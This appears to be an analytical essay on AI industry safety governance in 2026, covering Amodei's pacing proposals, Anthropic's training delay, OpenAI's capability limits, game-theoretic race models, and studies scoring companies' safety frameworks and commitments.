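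In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause only if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, so Amodei's view of 2023 is consistent with that promise. But Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, about seven months before he concluded that it was time to slow down.

The source of an extra year or two is also unclear. Amodei writes in his November essay that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Giving up the entire lead would therefore gain American companies a year at most. Gaining two years would require holding China back with export controls or reaching an agreement with it, both of which Amodei favours.

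### Five principles for a law

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei outlined what an American law should contain. Lifland (2026) quotes most of the details and responds to them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI will advance.

Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable, but only through a defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic had reason to want such a process after June, when officials gave it 90 minutes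 to fix or withdraw two models.

The other two principles would directly limit speed. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He sees many activities between that and ordinary uses such as writing code to filter data, and he proposes the waiting period as a way to set a limit somewhere in that range.

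The last principle is pacing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wants to stop companies from training or deploying a model above a given level of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. This closely resembles the if-then commitment Anthropic adopted in 2023, except that the government would enforce it and it would bind every frontier company. That would answer Anthropic's main objection to its old promise, that a company acting alone would fall behind.

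Part 2 also differs from the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress weeks earlier, which would have overridden parts of state law. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points.

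### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next generation of models in November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. The company moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by then.

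Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

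Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

The 14-day wait affects only Anthropic's own research, whereas the four-month hold on the Mythos models mostly affected customers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

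The same report takes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive pressure on AI companies. This seems right. Anthropic adopted about a sixth to a quarter of the wait that its chief executive thinks the law should require. That is consistent with his view that slowing down requires coordination, but it also shows that he is prepared to have Anthropic adopt only a small part of that wait on its own.

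### How much slower this makes AI

A two-week wait does not delay research by two weeks, because staff can go on using the previous model. If the wait lasts *w* days, and research runs at speed *a* with the old model and speed *b* with the new one, then

delay = *w* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 14-day wait, researchers do 21 days' worth of unassisted work instead of 28. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing seven days' worth in three and a half days, so the wait delays them by that much. A 90-day wait would delay them by about 22 days. Four models with 14-day waits would delay research by two weeks in total, and larger jumps between models would mean longer delays.

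Lifland reports estimates from a much more detailed model. If companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait over the same period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

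By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic can keep researching better methods and improving its existing models during the delay.

So the measure that made headlines may matter least for the pace of AI. Lifland's figure depends on a contestable model of how AI research works, but it would have to be about 15 times too low for the delay in capabilities to approach six weeks. The figure also leaves out the transfer of staff, which could matter more. Moving more than 100 people, some of them very senior, out of capability work could slow every later model, and that slowdown would not appear in any schedule.

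The delay did lead to safety work. Amodei said that it helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to say how much safer Anthropic is without knowing how serious those issues were, but a company with that many to fix probably wasn't ready to protect a more valuable model in November.

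### What Amodei gives up and what he keeps

Amodei no longer claims that safeguards do not slow development. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would halve its lead.

He has also weakened the deadline claim that the threat of a pause gets safety work done on time. He now believes that safety work cannot keep up with AI development at full speed, however hard a company tries. But he still thinks a threat is useful. Anthropic will not start training in January unless he is satisfied with its progress on safety, and his proposed law would put every other developer in the same position.

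In the September essay, he repeats that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. He adds that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is true of the companies' relative positions, which stay the same if they all wait six weeks, but customers and patients still get everything six weeks later.

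Amodei understands the harm of delaying medical progress. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated 50 years ago. He argues that even with a slowdown, "progress will still seem fast". That is plausible if AI is about to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, as he forecast in 2024. But some people would still die during a delay of a year or two, so the case for slowing down has to be that it prevents something worse. That case doesn't depend on the claim that safeguards bring the benefits sooner by building trust.

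He still rejects a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

Many critics disagree with him about that. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that operational excellence and moderate caution will make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's word "infeasible" reasonably describes an indefinite halt by one country, but it is a weaker objection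 to a temporary halt meant to produce an agreement.

### Whether Anthropic's rules required the delay

No written framework seems to have required Anthropic to wait. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next models. He calls Anthropic's measures voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

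In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Amodei did not invoke this promise, and a company that is rarely more than a few months ahead could easily argue that its lead is too small for the promise to apply.

The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February might well have required a delay, because the company announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That month it also postponed a training run to improve its security. This was close to what the old policy would have required, but Anthropic's managers chose the security standard and the length of the delay themselves. Amodei's paragraph describes the standard only as higher than what Anthropic had at the time, so outsiders will have trouble judging in January whether the company has met it.

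### Was it a real delay?

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic was passing off a natural gap as caution. After pretraining one group of models, a company normally spends time and computing power on the later stages of training before it begins the next group. If Anthropic would have done this until January anyway, it gave up nothing by waiting.

Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that somebody would expose it. This is fairly persuasive, given that more than a thousand employees in the industry have signed a statement about slowing down. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is expensive and hard to explain as a scheduling trick. But neither reply rules out that the delay partly overlapped with time Anthropic needed anyway. It might have needed three of the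 six weeks for other work, and its staff would probably see nothing scandalous in calling all six a safety delay.

The public can't check this because it doesn't know when training would otherwise have begun. METR can get much closer to an answer. It has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for its November assessment, and embedded evaluators could compare dated training plans with records of how the company used its computers. They could also check whether the security work was finished when training started. If METR published its findings, they would be much better evidence than Amodei's word.

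RogerDearnaley also suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little of its lead over OpenAI by delaying, though it could still lose ground to Google. Constantin noted that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models.

### The stock market listing

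Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) drew attention to the timing. A cynic could suspect that the company waited until it had collected $81 billion from investors to tell them its next model would be late. Amodei wrote only that the decision was recent, so it could have come before or after the listing.

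ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, which suggests that investors did not see the news as bad. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the previous week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also noted the jump and added that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community.

The rise slightly supports the commercial claim, since it suggests that a company's share price will not necessarily fall if the company waits. But one day's trading can have many causes, and investors may have judged that six weeks would make no difference to Anthropic's business. If they were right, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggested.

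The timing may also be political. The six weeks run out in January, when the new Congress takes its seats, and one commenter suspected that the delay was for Congress's benefit. Amodei's own description is partly consistent with this, since he calls Anthropic's measures a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt.

### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Later that day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

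Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. A developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The second principle is almost the same as Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach a threshold without better safety. The main difference is that Amodei also wants to use the waiting period to limit how fast AI improves, whereas Altman and Brockman concentrate on how capable it becomes. A waiting period is simpler to run than a capability limit, because regulators need only a calendar and a rule about which models count, not a way to measure capability.

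OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave a probability of one in ten to each word that actually came next would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, which is a better score. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and tracks general ability fairly well, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous improvements. It is also unclear what score would correspond to a given distance from human intelligence.

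Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposals are more specific, and Anthropic has begun to follow some of them. OpenAI can reply that it has already stopped training twice. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that careful companies need shared rules so they are not left behind. Lotz (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies now acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

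OpenAI still plans to automate AI research. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, lists three things as part of its first goal: building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and keeping people involved in the process. The plan is compatible with a limit on how capable the resulting models may become, but less so with a waiting period, because a developer that depends on an automated researcher would lose more by setting its best one aside for two or three months.

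### Whether shared rules protect the leaders

Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is natural because the two companies asking for shared limits are among the leaders. A smaller rival could see an agreement that lets the leaders all slow down without losing their positions as a way to keep them in front. Competition law exists partly to prevent this, which is presumably why some of the coordination Amodei wants is legally difficult. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

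Whether regulation favours the leading companies depends on the rule. Risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators have fixed costs that a trillion-dollar company can bear more easily than a new one, so they favour the leaders unless the law exempts smaller developers. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, so they would exempt most start-ups but not one that was about to catch up with the leaders.

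Waiting periods and capability thresholds, by contrast, tend to slow the leading company more than its rivals, because it reaches them first. Rivals with weaker models can carry on while it waits. Suppose one company is three months ahead and has to set its new model aside for 90 days, while its nearest rival has no new model to set aside. The leader would still have a better product to sell, but it would lose the new model's help with research for those 90 days.

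## Whether competition spreads safeguards or weakens them

Amodei and Altman both want shared limits on speed, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. But Amodei also believes that competition can spread good safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top." Two papers that predate the first safety frameworks help explain when competition spreads safeguards and when it weakens them.

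### A race to the bottom in numbers

In a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. It has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
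- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds if another team wins.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

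The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skimping on safety helps. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so skimping on safety will seldom decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always will if they range from 0 to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

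*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Suppose two teams both start at a safety level of 0.8, with µ and *e* both equal to 1. If one team dropped to 0.79, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.8 to it, so it would gain about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be slightly more dangerous, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so it cuts safety, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

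The chance of disaster is then 50%, and neither team is more likely to win than before. Racing lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.5 under complete safety to 0.25. Both teams would therefore prefer that they both be careful, although neither wants to be the only careful one.

More competitors make this worse. With five teams and the same settings, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In the two-team race, both teams choose complete safety if enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5 or if µ doubles to 2.

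More surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from one in two to two in three if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, because the other team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. The average lead in this example is a third, so the leader's safety level is usually low. Anthropic's current policy is similar in that it commits the company to delay only if it has a significant lead.

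The percentages are not forecasts about real companies, because the race happens once and has a single winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and the one in second place can still make a lot of money. In the race model, such a market has low enmity, which should make companies more careful. The teams also have no customers who might prefer a safe product. But the example shows that fear of an accident may not be enough to keep developers careful. A disaster wipes out everything the winning team would have gained, yet the teams still cut their precautions because losing is just as bad.

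### When caution pays

In most industries, competition doesn't push safety down to an unacceptable level. Drug companies, for example, profit from reaching the market early but seldom compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the most likely explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. This keeps even the lowest safety standards in those industries at a level that most people accept.

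All three, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the same pressures were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Regulators may struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country.

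Askell and colleagues did not claim that a race to the bottom was inevitable. Such a race requires a real advantage to being first, and in some markets latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their paper is about what happens if being first is at least moderately valuable.

Their argument can be put as a rough calculation. Let *K* be everything a safeguard costs a company, including lost sales. Let *v* be the extra revenue from customers who value the safeguard, *q* the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, and *L* what the company itself would lose in one. The safeguard pays for itself if

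*v* + *q* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100 million and makes a $50 billion accident one percentage point less likely. On average, it saves society $500 million. But if the company would bear only $5 billion of the damage, the safeguard saves the company only $50 million. The company will lose money on the safeguard unless customers pay at least $50 million more for the safer product.

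A race to the top can therefore start if buyers can observe safety. If they can't tell whether an advertised safeguard works, a company can earn the extra revenue just by advertising one. Recruits can also reward safer companies, as they do in Amodei's account, but before they join they have the same difficulty judging whether safeguards work.

Companies also have more reason to adopt safeguards if they are hurt by the accidents they cause. A company that had to pay for the full $50 billion of damage would want the safeguard even if no customer cared about it.

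Finally, companies need to be able to verify one another's safeguards, because *K* depends on whether rivals adopt them too. Suppose $70 million of the $100 million is sales lost to competitors that launch sooner. If every company adopts the safeguard, nobody loses those sales and the cost falls to $30 million. That is less than the $50 million the company saves, so the safeguard pays for itself without help from customers. But a company can't count on this unless it can check that its rivals have adopted the safeguard.

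Askell and colleagues list five things that make such cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains, little to lose if others cheat, little to gain by cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Verification mainly helps with trust, but it also limits the damage from cheating because companies can detect it early. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

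The case for verification is consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not model teams that could check each other's precautions. They also warned that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

These conditions hold only partly in AI. Customers quickly notice when a filter refuses their request, but they can't see whether a company could stop a spy from stealing its model. Customers may also mean something different by safety. Mills reports that the leading companies have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer. An open-weight model may well be safer for a bank that wants to keep its data on its own computers, but it gives the public less protection against misuse, because anyone who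 downloads it can remove the safeguards.

Mills adds that people who expect AI companies to be careful often cite the threat of lawsuits or prosecution. This threat should matter more as companies become richer and have more to lose. But it is weakest for the largest disasters, which are the main concern of safety frameworks. Companies have begun to let outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, check their safeguards, but these evaluators depend on the companies for access.

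### How the frameworks spread

The growing number of frameworks is the most obvious evidence that competition may spread safeguards. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The number had more than doubled since the start of that year.

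Some of this was imitation, even by a leading company. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta had published that framework after OpenAI published its first. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the basic idea came from METR, not from a competitor.

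Governments also asked for frameworks, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul many AI companies promised to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs, but more than half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025, after making that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had made the promise but not kept it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

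A company might have signed in Seoul because its rivals did, so the effects of the summit and of competition are hard to separate. But a pure race to the top should have worked without a summit, and it should have put pressure on the six companies that broke their promise to publish safety frameworks. Concern for their reputations evidently wasn't enough to make them do it.

The law is now a third reason to have a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and a company that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. From 2026 onwards, a new framework from a large developer is weak evidence that competition prompted it, because the law may have required it.

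The fine is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could be much more damaging. Punishing companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make fewer promises or word them vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Whether the substance spread too

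Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

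The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and comes from industries with decades of experience. The researchers scored only what the frameworks promised, so a company could do badly despite good unpublished practices, or do well while breaking its promises. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

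Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked instead for evidence of action. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House, nearly all of them in 2023. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Two researchers independently scored each company using what it had made public by the end of 2024, and the whole group settled disagreements. The average score was 53%.

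Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for its framework) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

Among the other frameworks, G42's scored 24%, xAI's 16%, Magic's 11% and Naver's 10%. On the White House commitments, IBM scored 53% and Salesforce 50%, while Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%.

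The two sets of percentages measure different things, so the higher numbers in the last column don't mean that companies do more than they promise. But the rankings are similar, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead both. This suggests that a detailed framework has some connection to what a company does, although both studies give higher scores to companies that publish more.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help, since the forum publishes guidance and helps companies share information. The gap may also exist because the richest and most careful companies were the most likely to join. Wang and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for a similar gap between early and late signatories. They think the early signatories' business practices probably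 fitted the commitments better from the start.

Companies did much better on some commitments than on others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Some companies probably keep their security measures secret for good reasons, so their actual protections may be better than their scores. Still, one would expect this pattern if companies do most about what buyers can see.

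Companies know a lot about one another's capabilities and much less about one another's safeguards. The two earlier papers suggest that this combination is unfortunate, because knowing about rivals' capabilities can intensify a race, and companies would need to know about one another's safeguards to trust each other.

The labelling of AI-generated images and sound is more encouraging. The eight companies that made such content averaged 84% on the commitment to label it, and six of them helped run the coalition that sets a common technical standard. Outsiders can check a label, and a company loses few customers by adding one. Companies find it much harder to agree on safeguards that are expensive and that outsiders cannot see.

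Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A race to the top that worked well would have closed much of this gap, because those provisions were already public. The gap was widest for governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median was 20%. AI companies could have adopted internal auditors and senior risk officers, which banks and airlines have long used, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

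Companies that weren't leaders in AI had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and leading companies could learn from their provisions. But a promise is easier to make if a company's models are unlikely ever to reach the threshold at which it applies.

### What the frameworks said about pausing

Frameworks can slow AI down most directly through promises to pause, but these promises were weak. No company scored above 50% on having a clear policy to stop development if its safeguards fell short, and four scored exactly 50%.

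OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical thresholds but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic still promised to pause training at the time, but its language about released models was looser. Meta promised to stop if it could not reduce the risk enough, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

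Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which had been one of the four strongest pause policies. Stelling and colleagues credited the company with explaining its reasons at length, and contrasted this with two revisions made while they were working.

In one of these, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, from August 2025, also omitted the specific capability thresholds in the February draft. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI gave no clear justification for removing the thresholds, though it may have had technical objections to them.

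Google DeepMind made the other revision. Its earlier framework had defined a threshold for AI research partly by a concrete example, a doubling of the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The new one referred only to "historical rates" and no longer named the internal councils responsible for decisions. However, Google DeepMind's framework was the only one to cover all four main dangers on the researchers' list, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the danger OpenAI had dropped from its own framework that year.

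So safety frameworks have spread considerably further than substantive safety commitments. Twelve companies had a framework, four had a moderately clear policy on pausing, and all three of the revisions that the study discusses loosened something important. The frameworks still have some value. OpenAI's slowed the development of Astra in 2026, and a company with even a vague framework has to employ people who test for dangerous abilities. But it is easier for a company to copy a rival's framework than to match its willingness to wait.

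### If a rival releases first

Several frameworks cover what happens if another company is less careful. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI remains more protective than the rival and meets several other conditions.

By May 2025 Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reversed its 2023 refusal to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Its February 2026 policy has since replaced the 2025 version.

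Meta's framework has much the same effect because its threshold covers only attacks that a model would "uniquely" enable. If a rival's model already lets people carry out an attack, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold. Meta then has no requirement to relax and, presumably, no exception to announce. Google DeepMind's revised framework adds a provision that lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

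A hypothetical example illustrates the developers' reasoning. Suppose that terrorists have a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack this year without AI. One model without safeguards raises this to 5%, and a second raises it only to 5.2%, because anyone who wants help can already get it from the first. A company's own safeguards therefore reduce the risk by four percentage points if its rival's model has safeguards, but by only 0.2 points if it doesn't. The company's customers face the same refusals in both cases, so it seems reasonable to drop the safeguards when they reduce the risk by only a twentieth as much.

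But the rival can use the same argument. If neither company has safeguards, each can truthfully say that adding its own would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points, although adding both would reduce it by 4.2. Each may wait for the other to move first. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to OpenAI's clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry, since one company's lower standard becomes part of the baseline for the rest.

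This situation is slightly more hopeful than the two-team race, in which a team gains by cutting its precautions even if its rival is careful. Here, two companies that already have safeguards both have good reason to keep them, because each company's safeguards are worth most when the other's are in place. But one careless developer can undermine the arrangement for everybody, and several developers have no framework at all.

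An open-weight release would do this permanently, since the developer can't take the model back. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A company that applied its clause freely might therefore keep a given safeguard for only about a year. By then it would probably have a more capable model with no open equivalent, and the clause would not exempt that model from safeguards. The clauses are most worrying when a rival at the frontier releases a comparable model at about the same time.

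OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer is a partial defence. Two companies with this rule can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may drop to the other's level. But the rule sets no minimum. If a careless company's safeguards rated 20 out of 100, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own from 90 to 21 and still comply with this part of the clause. To stop well before that, it would have to rely on its other conditions and its own judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

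A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards when a rival's are weaker could do less harm and still keep careful companies from falling behind. An outside body would have to confirm that the rival's model was comparable, and the company would have to restore its original safeguards once the rival improved its own. OpenAI has an opportunity to make these changes. It has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
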